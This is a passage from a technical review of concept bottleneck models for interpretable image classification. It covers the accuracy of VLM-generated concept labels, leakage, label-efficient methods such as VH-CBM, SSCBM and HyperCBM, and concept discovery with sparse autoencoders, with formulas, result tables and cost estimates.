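Many of the AUC values are puzzlingly low. Guessing should give 0.5, so an average of 0.25 would mean that images without the concept usually rank above images with it. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores only the share of images that have the concept. That share is about 0.12 on Shapes3d, where each image has five of the 42 concepts, and about 0.2 on CUB, and every model scores above these levels. Whatever the explanation, the values are safer for comparing models than for judging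 any one of them.

A disentanglement score of 0.28 on Shapes3d is what a concept would get if its usefulness were spread evenly over about 15 of the 42 true concepts. In the models that use CLIP's scores, the concept "green object" also responded to green and lime floors and walls. CLIP evidently detected green in the picture without identifying which part was green.

### Where the leakage measure works and where it fails

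Leakage was highest on CelebA, where the CBM with LLaVA's labels scored 0.99. The prompt may be to blame. The class in this dataset is the person's gender, so LLaVA had just been told the gender when it answered whether the person wore lipstick. If that influenced its answers, the labels for many concepts would partly record gender, and a model trained on them would learn to do the same. Its "wearing lipstick" concept did also carry information about arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. (The value of 0.99 is hard to square with the model's own F1 of 0.95, because such high leakage requires almost perfect answers from nearly every subset of concepts.)

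The low leakage on CUB is weak evidence that the concept values contain only the information their names suggest. Label-free CBM identified species almost as well as the CBM with human labels, although its concepts were far worse, so its concept values probably contain other information about the species. The leakage measure can't detect this because it counts only what the predicted values add to the true ones, and CUB's true concepts, which come from a table of species, already identify the bird almost perfectly. Debole and colleagues also warn that models with poor answers automatically get low leakage scores.

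Across all 75 trained models, leakage rose with answer quality (rank correlation 0.64). Debole and colleagues take this as a sign that models can improve their answers by using unintended information. The evidence is weaker than 75 independent models would provide, because these are five nearly identical runs of each of the 15 combinations in the table.

Some errors came from training rather than from the VLM. On CUB, Grounding DINO's labels had an AUC of 0.98, but the model trained on them learned concepts with an AUC of only 0.79. With LLaVA's labels, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.43.

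### How poor concepts can give good answers

Suppose a network describes each image with just two activations, $a$ and $b$. Someone adds two meaningless concepts, "fifth" and "record", with the values

$$\text{fifth} = 2a + b, \qquad \text{record} = a - b$$

Adding "fifth" and "record" gives $3a$, and subtracting twice "record" from "fifth" gives $3b$. The last part of the model can therefore recover both activations and classify the image exactly as it would without concepts. An explanation such as "zebra, because of 'fifth' and 'record'" would describe the arithmetic accurately but give the user no useful information.

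Tapli and colleagues point out that many VLM-based CBMs are built in just this way. One weighted sum turns activations $f(x)$ into concepts, and another turns concepts into answers:

$$W_f\,(W_c\, f(x)) = (W_f W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x)$$

The two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the concepts need not matter. Tapli and colleagues trained such models on 100 classes of ImageNet, using random strings of letters as concepts and then words from Roman law. Both versions exceeded 85% accuracy. The argument holds strictly only if there are at least as many independent concepts as activations. A shorter list restricts the model, but often not by much.

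Tapli and colleagues compute the concepts with a small nonlinear network, which prevents the two steps from collapsing into one. This makes the choice of concepts matter more, but a concept's exact value can still carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* why even a fairly short list may be enough. Activations tend to vary in far fewer independent ways than there are neurons, so a modest number of random mixtures can preserve nearly all their information. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, random concepts did almost as well as the same number of real concepts from Broden, GPT-3 or other sources.

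Debole and colleagues used 112 concepts for CUB, while the original methods used longer lists, with 370 for Label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. They suggest that longer lists raise accuracy by letting through more information about the answer.

### Which labelling errors do harm

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat the VLM as a stand-in for the true labelling function, which would give the right label for every image. Write $c^*(x)$ for the true label of a concept, $\tilde{c}(x)$ for the VLM's label and $p(x)$ for the model's prediction. With the usual losses, training a weighted sum of activations on the VLM's labels settles where the average prediction error, multiplied by the activations, is zero:

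$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x) - \tilde{c}(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

Training on true labels would settle where the same expression with $c^*$ is zero. To see how far the model is from that point, add and subtract $\tilde{c}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - c^*) f\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tilde{c}) f\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*) f\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*) f\big]$$

If the right-hand side is zero, the model has learned the same concept as it would from true labels. That happens if the VLM makes no mistakes, or if its mistakes are unrelated to the activations and cancel out. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a VLM that reports a boat whenever it detects water. It makes all its mistakes on images with high "water" activations, so the model learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. More photographs of the same kind won't correct this.

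They tested this on Elements, a set of simple computer-generated shapes with known colours and textures. Each image shows one object from one of 36 classes, such as "red striped square". The third column of the table gives the accuracy when the last part of the model is trained as usual. The fourth gives the accuracy when they replaced that part with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, which works only if the concepts match their names.

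| Concept labels for training | Concept accuracy | Answers, trained last part | Answers, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained last part of the model hides every failure. With Grounding DINO's labels, the model classified every image correctly, but when the correct rule replaced the trained part, it did barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. As with Park and colleagues' bird models, its concept accuracy of 85% is misleading because most concepts are absent from any one image. Grounding DINO often failed to detect those that were present.

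Random noise did almost no harm here but ruined the bird models, probably because the amount of data differed. Schmalwasser and colleagues' argument is about averages over unlimited images, while CUB has few training photographs per species.

Random flips also don't quite meet the paper's condition. A flip can only lower a label of 1 or raise a label of 0, so the errors depend on whether the concept is present. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a model should learn to assign a probability of 75% to images with the concept and 25% to the others. These probabilities are wrong, but a cut-off of 50% still separates the two groups perfectly.

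Schmalwasser and colleagues propose choosing between VLMs by measuring how strongly each one's errors correlate with the activations. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best choice by this criterion. But the differences are tiny, and Grounding DINO's labels gave by far the worst answers under the correct rule. The size and type of a VLM's errors therefore also matter when choosing one. Measuring any of these properties requires true labels for at least some images.

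### The case for machine labels

A team with no VLM and no concept labels for its own images can borrow labelled images from elsewhere, as post-hoc CBM does with Broden. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this option on Elements too. When they trained the concepts on perfectly labelled but visually different images, such as abstract patterns, the correct rule gave only 21% accuracy. The labels from CLIP and DINOv3 contained errors but did better because they were for the Elements images themselves.

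A team can estimate the mismatch without concept labels by training a classifier to tell the borrowed images from its own. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, the estimate correlated with the concepts' actual loss of accuracy at more than 0.9.

Language models can also supply useful knowledge when there are few labelled photographs. With one per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over its 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. With all the training data, LaBo was slightly behind, at 85.7% to the classifier's 87.4%. The gain with one photograph per class is better evidence than the full-data accuracy that the phrases matter, because LaBo's initial weights link each phrase to the class GPT-3 wrote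 it for, and random strings would not help in this way.

Human labels are an imperfect standard as well. Careful people disagree about some of CelebA's concepts, such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young", so LLaVA's 69% precision on CelebA partly reflects differences of opinion. Even Barriuso's labels were not fully consistent when she labelled the same pictures twice. But disagreement among people doesn't make the VLM's labels right, and a CBM trained on one VLM's labels will reproduce that model's biases on every image.

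Most of this evidence comes from CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Debole and colleagues left larger VLMs to future work because of the compute they require. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show how many fewer.

Researchers could check a current model's labels by asking it about individual photographs without naming the class, then comparing its answers with those of people who looked at the same photographs. They could also word each question in several ways, because a label that changes with the wording is a poor basis for an explanation.

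## Expert labels on a few hundred images

It takes a radiologist to check whether a VLM is right that a tumour is "spiculated", meaning that thin spikes radiate from its edge, whereas anyone can check a label like "yellow belly". VLMs are also weak on such specialist concepts. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) tested two VLMs built for medical scans on the terms radiologists use to describe tumours, and the AUC was around 0.50, no better than guessing. Specialists therefore still have to supply these labels, and several recent methods try to work with only a few hundred labelled images.

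### How dermatologists labelled SkinCon

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,886 photographs of skin disease labelled with 48 concepts. Of these, 3,230 come from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection gathered from two online medical atlases. The other 656 come from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), where biopsies confirmed every diagnosis.

Dermatologists already share a vocabulary, whereas Barriuso had to invent names for ADE20K's objects. Two dermatologists, with five and six years of experience, chose the 48 terms before looking at the images. A single dermatologist then ticked the terms that applied to each image, and rejected another 460 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k as unusable. Even standard terms can be hard to apply when they depend on sizes that are difficult to judge from a photograph. A plaque, for example, is a raised area more than 1 cm wide but less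 than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. One dermatologist looked at 323 photographs with their labels and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 labels, or 97.6%. This check couldn't reveal concepts that the labeller had missed, because the interface showed only the ticked terms. Other dermatologists then labelled 956 photographs from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure covers all 48 terms, it is weak evidence, because a typical photograph has only about three of them, so someone who ticked nothing would also agree about 94% of the time.

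Some concepts are much rarer than others. "Erythema" (redness) applies to 2,139 of the 3,230 Fitzpatrick photographs, but "abscess" and "burrow" apply to only five each. Concept activation vectors stopped improving at about 50 examples, and only 22 of the 48 concepts had that many. At the same rate, finding 50 examples of "burrow" would take about 32,000 photographs.

Correct labels can still lead to a misleading model. When Daneshjou and colleagues built a bottleneck model from the 22 concepts, "ulcer" counted towards a malignant diagnosis, as it should, but "scar" counted strongly towards a benign one. This is misleading because skin cancers can return beside the scar from an earlier operation. The collection probably has few such cases.

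### The price of a specialist's time

Daneshjou and colleagues report no hours or wages, so any price is a guess. Suppose a dermatologist costs 120 dollars an hour, ten times the rate assumed earlier for crowd workers. At 30 seconds per photograph, labelling all 3,886 would take 32 hours and cost about 3,900 dollars. At two seconds for each of the 48 terms on every photograph, it would take 104 hours and cost about 12,400 dollars.

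Labelling costs less when specialists are used only for the hard cases. In *WBCAtt* (2023), biomedical students labelled 11 attributes in each of 10,298 images of white blood cells and discussed ambiguous cases with pathologists. The students knew each cell's type, so they may have recorded what is typical of the type rather than what the image showed.

### Asking for cheap, informative labels first

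Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, put relative prices on individual concepts. They used chest x-rays with 13 concepts, and the task was to say whether the x-ray was normal. After consulting specialists, they set three prices:

- 1 for concepts that a non-expert can recognise, such as a fracture or a medical device
- 3 for concepts that need a nurse or physician, such as an enlarged heart
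- 10 for concepts that need a radiologist

Their method decides which concepts a person should check while the model is in use. It asks for one true value at a time and updates the answer, until the budget runs out. At each step it picks the concept $i$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha H_i + \beta I_i - \gamma q_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the model's uncertainty about the concept, $I_i$ is the concept's expected influence on the answer, and $q_i$ is its price. The method scales all three to between 0 and 1 and sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ using a small validation set. With equal weights, a fracture with an uncertainty of 0.6, an influence of 0.5 and a price of 0.1 scores 1.0. A concept that needs a radiologist, with values of 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0, scores 0.6, so the method selects the fracture.

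Taken literally, the paper's formula for the influence term is flawed because it averages the answer's probability over the concept's possible values before comparing it with the current probability. Suppose the model gives "normal" a probability of 50%, and learning whether there is a fracture would change this to 10% or 90% with equal chance. The average is still 50%, so the influence is zero, even though asking about the fracture would make the model much more certain. In tests on CUB, the term still improved the choice of questions.

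According to the paper's abstract, five questions gave gains of 5 to 10% over competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. In the results section, the gain is 20 to 25% over any fixed order of questions. On the chest x-rays, taking prices into account gave better results for the same spending.

The answers came from stored labels, not live experts. A program had extracted these labels from radiologists' reports, so the simulated non-expert was as reliable as a radiologist. The task also suits this approach unusually well, because a single confirmed abnormality shows that an x-ray isn't normal.

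Chauhan and colleagues save labour only after training, for which they used concept labels on 178,731 x-rays. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also saves labour only after training, by arranging concepts in nested sets so that an expert with little time can check a short list. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) tries to save labour during training, using uncertainty and influence to choose which concept labels to collect for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers.

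### Spreading a few labels with a Gaussian process

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a small set of human labels with a VLM's measure of how similar images are. Their model, VH-CBM, takes four steps:

1. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Similar images usually have similar embeddings.
2. People label the concepts in a small number of images.
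3. A Gaussian process for each concept uses these labels to estimate the concept's value in every other image.
4. A weighted sum of the estimates predicts the answer. This part trains on the whole training set, which needs class labels but no further concept labels.

VH-CBM uses only image embeddings, either from CLIP or from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. It does not use the VLM to judge whether a concept, such as a yellow belly, is present.

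A Gaussian process estimates an unknown quantity at new points from its values at known points, and also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that nearby points have similar values. A function called the kernel determines how quickly this similarity fades with distance. For two embeddings $z_a$ and $z_b$, VH-CBM uses

$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_a - z_b\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

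The length scale $\rho$ controls how far a label's influence reaches, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. The program learns both from the labelled images, starting from $\rho = 1.41$ and $\alpha = 1$. With these starting values, two images 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.94, and two images 2 apart have a similarity of 0.37.

The simplest case has one labelled image with value $y$. If a new image has similarity $K$ to it, and the labels have a small noise variance of 0.01, then

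$$\text{estimate} = \frac{K}{1.01}\,y, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{K^2}{1.01}$$

If $y$ is 1, the nearer image gets an estimate of 0.93 with a variance of 0.13. The farther one gets 0.36 with a variance of 0.87, not much below the variance of 1 it would have without any labels. With more labelled images, the estimate combines all of them. (The full method also turns the values into probabilities and makes exclusive options, such as a red and a blue object, compete with each other.)

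Debole and colleagues use the uncertainty to choose what to label next. They start with 40 random images, labelled for every concept, then add labels in five rounds. In each round, the program draws 95 random images and selects the most uncertain concepts among them for labelling, up to the number of labels that 60 complete images would need. On CUB, this is 6,720 of the 10,640 possible labels per round. The final number of labels is the same as for 340 fully labelled images, but they are spread over more images.

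### What 340 images bought

The table shows how well each model predicted the concepts. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for "present" and one for "absent". A model that always answered "absent" would score about 0.45 on CUB and the skin lesions.

| Model | Human concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | All training images | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
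| Ordinary CBM | 340 images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | Equal to 340 images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Equal to 340 images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LaBo | None | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The 340 images make up 7% of the training set for CUB, 4.8% for the skin lesions, 1.4% for CelebA and 0.7% for Shapes3d. With the same amount of labelling, VH-CBM did better than the ordinary CBM on all four datasets. On CUB with DINOv3, and on the skin lesions with either embedding, it did slightly better than the ordinary CBM trained on all the labels.

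In that last comparison, the ordinary CBM used ResNet-18, a small and fairly old image network, while VH-CBM used embeddings from much more powerful ones. The result can't be due to more labels, but it mixes the benefit of the Gaussian process with the benefit of better image features.

For CUB, labelling 340 images takes 38,080 judgements, compared with about 537,000 for the whole training set. At two seconds per judgement, that is about 21 hours of work instead of 298. If a specialist is paid 120 dollars an hour, the labels cost about 2,500 dollars instead of 35,800.

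CUB exaggerates this saving because its labels describe species rather than individual images. Labelling each species once would take only 22,400 judgements, fewer than VH-CBM used, and would label every training image. The Gaussian process can also benefit from these shared labels. A random draw of 340 training images would include about 165 of the 200 species, and if a new bird's nearest labelled neighbour is of the same species, all the neighbour's labels are right for it. The CelebA results are better evidence that the method spreads labels for individual images, because people of the same gender differ in most concepts. On CelebA, the method recovered about half of the gap between 340 labelled images and the full set.

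The skin lesions are also a poor test because their seven "concepts" are diagnoses, exactly one of which applies to each image, and the task is to say whether the lesion is malignant. An explanation such as "malignant, because it is a melanoma" gives a doctor no visible feature to check. SkinCon's terms would have made a more useful test. The labelling was also simulated from existing labels on all four datasets, so nobody measured how long experts would take or how often they would disagree.

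### A simpler method does almost as well

Comparing VH-CBM with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings, separates the effect of the Gaussian process from that of the image features. VH-CBM predicted concepts better than the probe in six of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding. In the other two, DINOv3 on CelebA and DINOv3 on the skin lesions, the probe did as well or slightly better.

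In those comparisons, VH-CBM selected which concepts to label, while the probe learned from randomly chosen images. When both used random images, VH-CBM outperformed the probe in only four of the eight combinations after the last round.

Choosing labels by uncertainty made little difference to VH-CBM itself. Its concept score, averaged over the eight combinations, was 0.77 whether labels were chosen by uncertainty or at random. This may be partly because the program requests 63% of the available labels in each round, so it can skip only the 37% with the lowest uncertainty. The variance in the simple formula above also doesn't depend on $y$, so it identifies images far from any labelled one, but not images where a concept is hard to judge.

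Choosing labels also means an expert has to open 95 images per round instead of 60, and examining an image may take more work than ticking the boxes.

The clearer advantage of the Gaussian process is calibration. A calibrated model that gives 100 images an 80% probability of "black wings" is right about 80 of them. To measure this, Debole and colleagues sort the $n$ predictions by their probabilities $S_j$ and keep a running total of the errors, where $R_j$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not:

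$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j - S_j)$$

The calibration error is the distance between the highest and lowest values of this total. With CLIP embeddings on CUB, it was 0.02 for VH-CBM and 0.23 for the linear probe. On CelebA, it was 0.04 for VH-CBM and 0.28 for the probe, but on Shapes3d the probe was just as well calibrated as VH-CBM. A doctor who has time to check only a few concepts could rely on VH-CBM's probabilities to choose which ones.

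### Copying labels from similar images

*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also spreads labels between similar images, but with a simpler rule. Its model, SSCBM, finds the labelled images closest to an unlabelled one and averages their labels, with weights inversely proportional to distance. If the two nearest images are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, their labels get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. SSCBM also makes a second estimate by comparing each concept with the image region by region, and it is trained to make the two estimates agree.

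With 10% of the images labelled, its concept accuracy came close to that of models with all the labels:

| Dataset | SSCBM, 10% labelled | CBM, all labelled | Concept embedding model, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.9% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| AwA2 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| White blood cells | 94.0% | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Skin lesions, seven-point checklist | 73.7% | 74.3% | 77.2% |

On CUB, one labelled photograph per species gave 89.0%, but copying each labelled bird's values to the rest of its species would have given perfect training labels. The same applies to AwA2. On the blood cells, one labelled image for each of the five cell types gave 91.5%, which suggests that cell type determines most attributes.

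The skin lesion test is the hardest of the four. Accuracy on it rose from 66.6% with one labelled image per class to 76.5% with a fifth of the images labelled, so the extra labels evidently helped.

### High accuracy on SkinCon without recognising the concepts

In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend SSCBM by linking groups of related concepts and adapting the image comparison to medical scans. They tested the result, HyperCBM, on the 22 common concepts in SkinCon:

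| Share of images labelled | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.1% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 88.3% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 89.9% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 90.4% | 0.62 |

Judging by AUC, the model learned almost nothing from 1% of the labels. Its accuracy was still close to that with all the labels, but according to SkinCon's published counts, always giving the more common answer for each concept, without looking at the image, would be right about 89% of the time. Even with all the labels, HyperCBM recognised the concepts poorly, as did an ordinary CBM (0.62). The limit is probably the number of photographs or the image network, not the share of photographs with labels.

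HyperCBM did better on 671 ultrasound scans of a dangerous placental condition, with 45 concepts that two senior radiologists had confirmed. With 10% of the scans labelled, its concept AUC was 0.64. An ordinary CBM reached 0.58 with the same labels and 0.65 with all the scans labelled.

### Asking experts for percentages

A radiologist can also supply general knowledge instead of labels for particular images. Ma and Gilhuijs give their model the percentages of malignant and benign tumours that show each concept. For scans without concept labels, training pushes the model's average predictions towards these percentages.

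The same kind of knowledge sets the starting weights of the part that predicts the diagnosis. For concept $k$, the weight is

$$w_k = \text{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid k \text{ present}) - \text{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid k \text{ absent})$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 80% of spiculated tumours are malignant, but only 40% of the others, the weight is 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.80. With random starting weights, "spiculated" might begin as a sign of a benign tumour, and the model could then get the diagnosis right by learning the concept backwards. Removing these starting weights did more harm to the concepts than removing any other part of the method.

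With concept labels for 10% of patients, the concept AUC for breast masses rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Those labels were not the only ones involved, however, because Ma and Gilhuijs had calculated the percentages from the concept labels of all training patients. They also tried percentages based on general clinical knowledge, which don't have this problem. The table gives the concept AUC, averaged over models with labels for 0, 5, 10 and 20% of patients:

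| Type of tumour | Ordinary CBM | Percentages from clinical knowledge | Percentages from all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.585 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| Lung nodules | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

General knowledge accounted for most of the improvement for all three types. For breast masses, this knowledge consists of 36 percentages, one for each combination of the 18 concepts and two possible diagnoses.

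## Concepts found without labels

Most of the methods so far start with a list of concepts and look for each one in a network. In other methods, a program first finds recurring patterns in the network's activations, and a person or another model names them afterwards, so nobody has to decide in advance what to label.

An early example is ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), the 2019 method by Ghorbani and colleagues that groups similar segments of photographs. Someone who sees a group of striped segments can then call it "stripes". *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) criticises a later method that also groups segments, because it finds objects, parts and backgrounds, such as "airplane tail" or "sky", but does poorly on textures, colours and subtypes. *ConceptScope* instead uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that Hill and colleagues used in Concept Splitting. The other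 recent methods described below also use SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

An SAE's encoder turns the activations $a$ of an image into feature values $h$, only a few of them above zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those values:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which switches a feature off completely. Training adjusts the weights $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_E$ to minimise a loss over $N$ images:

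$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|a^{(i)} - \hat{a}^{(i)}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h^{(i)}\|_1\Big)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature values, so it penalises using many features. With $\lambda = 0.1$, switching on another feature at a strength of 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.04, so it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.04. A pattern that recurs in many images, such as stripes, is therefore likely to get its own feature, even though the loss contains no concept labels.

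Training an SAE produces a numbered list of features without names. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP's image features and names each SAE feature with the word from a large vocabulary whose CLIP embedding is closest to it. The features then serve as the concepts of a bottleneck model, so the method needs no concept labels.

However, the concept names can be strange. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which such a model misclassified a photograph of a great grey shrike as another species. The model's five main concepts for the photograph were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

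### Labelling returns in the middle

De Santis and colleagues propose a different method, the mechanistic CBM:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of an ordinary image classifier and discard features that almost never respond.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images, ten photographs that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. Merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
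3. For each concept, select up to 500 photographs in which the feature is active and equally many in which it is not. GPT-4.1 then labels the concept as present or absent in each photograph, working through grids of 25. Every request also includes a reference grid of the 25 photographs that activate the feature most.
4. Train a concept bottleneck on these labels, and then a weighted sum that predicts the class.

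Most combinations of image and concept remain unlabelled. The method marks them as unknown and leaves them out of the loss. If $\Omega$ is the set of labelled pairs of image $i$ and concept $k$, the concept part of the model minimises

$$L_{concept} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega} \text{BCE}\big(\hat{z}_k^{(i)}, z_k^{(i)}\big)$$

where $z$ is the label, $\hat{z}$ is the predicted probability, and BCE is the usual penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions.

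The third step is ordinary concept labelling, with a model as the annotator. De Santis and colleagues include it because a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. A feature named "red belly" might respond to red anywhere on the bird. Training on labels for "red belly" pushes the bottleneck towards the name's meaning, which may differ from the pattern the SAE found.

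Discovery makes labelling more efficient. If a concept appears in 0.5% of photographs, as dogs do in ADE20K, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five examples. If half the sample were instead chosen by feature activation, it should contain many more, provided the feature tracks the concept.

Labelling costs 14 cents per concept and naming costs 2 cents. At the two seconds per judgement and 12 dollars an hour assumed earlier, a person would take 33 minutes to give the same 1,000 labels and would cost 6.67 dollars. Labelling and naming all 2,648 concepts found with ImageNet costs about 424 dollars.

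Even at these prices, De Santis and colleagues could not label everything. Labelling all 1.28 million training images for every concept would take 3.4 billion labels and cost about 475,000 dollars at the same rate. (For CUB, with 278 concepts and about 6,000 training images, it would have cost only about 230 dollars.)

### What the labels bought

To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues restricted each one until, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the evidence it used about a class. This also limits leakage. They then measured how many images each model classified correctly:

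| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM, GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM, InternVL3.5 | 71.4% | 67.3% | 56.8% |
| VLG-CBM, every image labelled | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

With GPT-4.1, the mechanistic CBM beat every other bottleneck model on all three datasets. With InternVL3.5, an open model, its accuracy on ImageNet was 15 points lower. The SAE was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the models that named, labelled and merged the concepts. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more features were merged and ImageNet ended up with 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648.

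Good accuracy doesn't show that the concepts match their names. De Santis and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the CUB photographs for random phrases such as "bird pizza". The real concepts did better when explanations were limited to three to five concepts, but the random phrases worked about as well with ten or more.

The bottleneck predicted its own concepts with an average AUC of 0.90 on CUB and 0.89 on ImageNet. GPT-4.1 labelled the test images too, so these figures measure how well the bottleneck reproduces GPT-4.1's judgements, whether or not those judgements are right.

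De Santis and colleagues compared those judgements with human labels only for birds. They asked GPT-4.1 about 293 of CUB's original attributes, with 25 photographs for each. It agreed with the crowd workers on 65.9% of the labels when given only the attribute's name, and on 69.5% when also given the reference grid. Showing one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement must come from the crowd workers' mistakes, but the improvement with single photographs suggests that the grids made GPT-4.1 less accurate.

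A feature that mixes attributes could also mislead the annotator through the reference grid. To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference photographs with images of a second attribute. Among photographs that lacked the first attribute, GPT-4.1 wrongly labelled 23.2% of those with the second attribute as showing the first, compared with 19.8% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 293 of these photographs had the second attribute, so the data are also consistent with an increase of up to about eight percentage points.

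### What seven dollars leaves out

ConceptScope uses discovered concepts to study datasets rather than to build a classifier. Choi and Lim trained an SAE with 32,768 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. They dropped features that never responded strongly or that responded to too many images, which left 3,103. They then gave GPT-4o the top five images for each remaining feature, with the irrelevant regions masked, and had it name the feature in two or three words. Naming all 3,103 cost about $7, or a quarter of a cent each.

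That price doesn't include checking the names or training the SAE, which took about 22 hours on one graphics card, judging by the reported time per step. To check the names, Choi and Lim looked at examples themselves and had a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, name the same features. They compared each pair of names using OpenAI's text embeddings, and the average similarity in meaning was 0.86 out of 1.

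An average of 0.86 leaves room for names that differ a good deal, since "textured" and "knitted fringe" scored 0.81 on the same scale, and "vehicles" and "convertible cars" scored 0.88. Two models can also make the same mistake, especially when they see the same five images. Five images of brown dogs on grass, for example, could come from a feature that responds to dogs, brown fur or grass.

A proper check would include photographs that activate the feature weakly or not at all. If three people each judged 20 photographs per feature at two seconds per photograph, checking 3,103 features would take 103 hours in total and cost about 1,240 dollars, or 177 times as much as naming them.

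Choi and Lim tested the features against human labels, using six datasets with known attributes. For each attribute, they used labelled training images to find the best-matching feature and set a cut-off. On new images, these features reached an average F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for judging the attribute from LLaVA-NeXT's captions. Scores were lower for textures (0.57) and emotions (0.55).

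This is good evidence that SAE features can track many familiar concepts, but it doesn't test the names GPT-4o gave, because the labels alone determined which feature stood for which attribute. The comparison also favours the SAE, since the caption method had no labelled examples to learn from.

### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

With fewer concepts, there are fewer names to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start with a large pool of unnamed SAE features and an ordinary classifier, which they call the teacher. Their method builds a small bottleneck model by adding one feature at a time:

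1. Find the images on which the small model's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. Find the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the small model, and list the features active there.
3. Add the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference, then retrain the small model.

Let $R$ be the part of the teacher's output that the chosen features can't yet explain, and $c_j$ the values of feature $j$ over all images. The score of a candidate is

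$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|_2}{\|c_j\|_2}$$

With four images and one output, $R$ might be (1, 1, 0, 0). A feature with values (1, 1, 0, 0) then scores 1.41, while one with values (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1. The first feature ranks higher because it is active only on the images where the small model still goes wrong.

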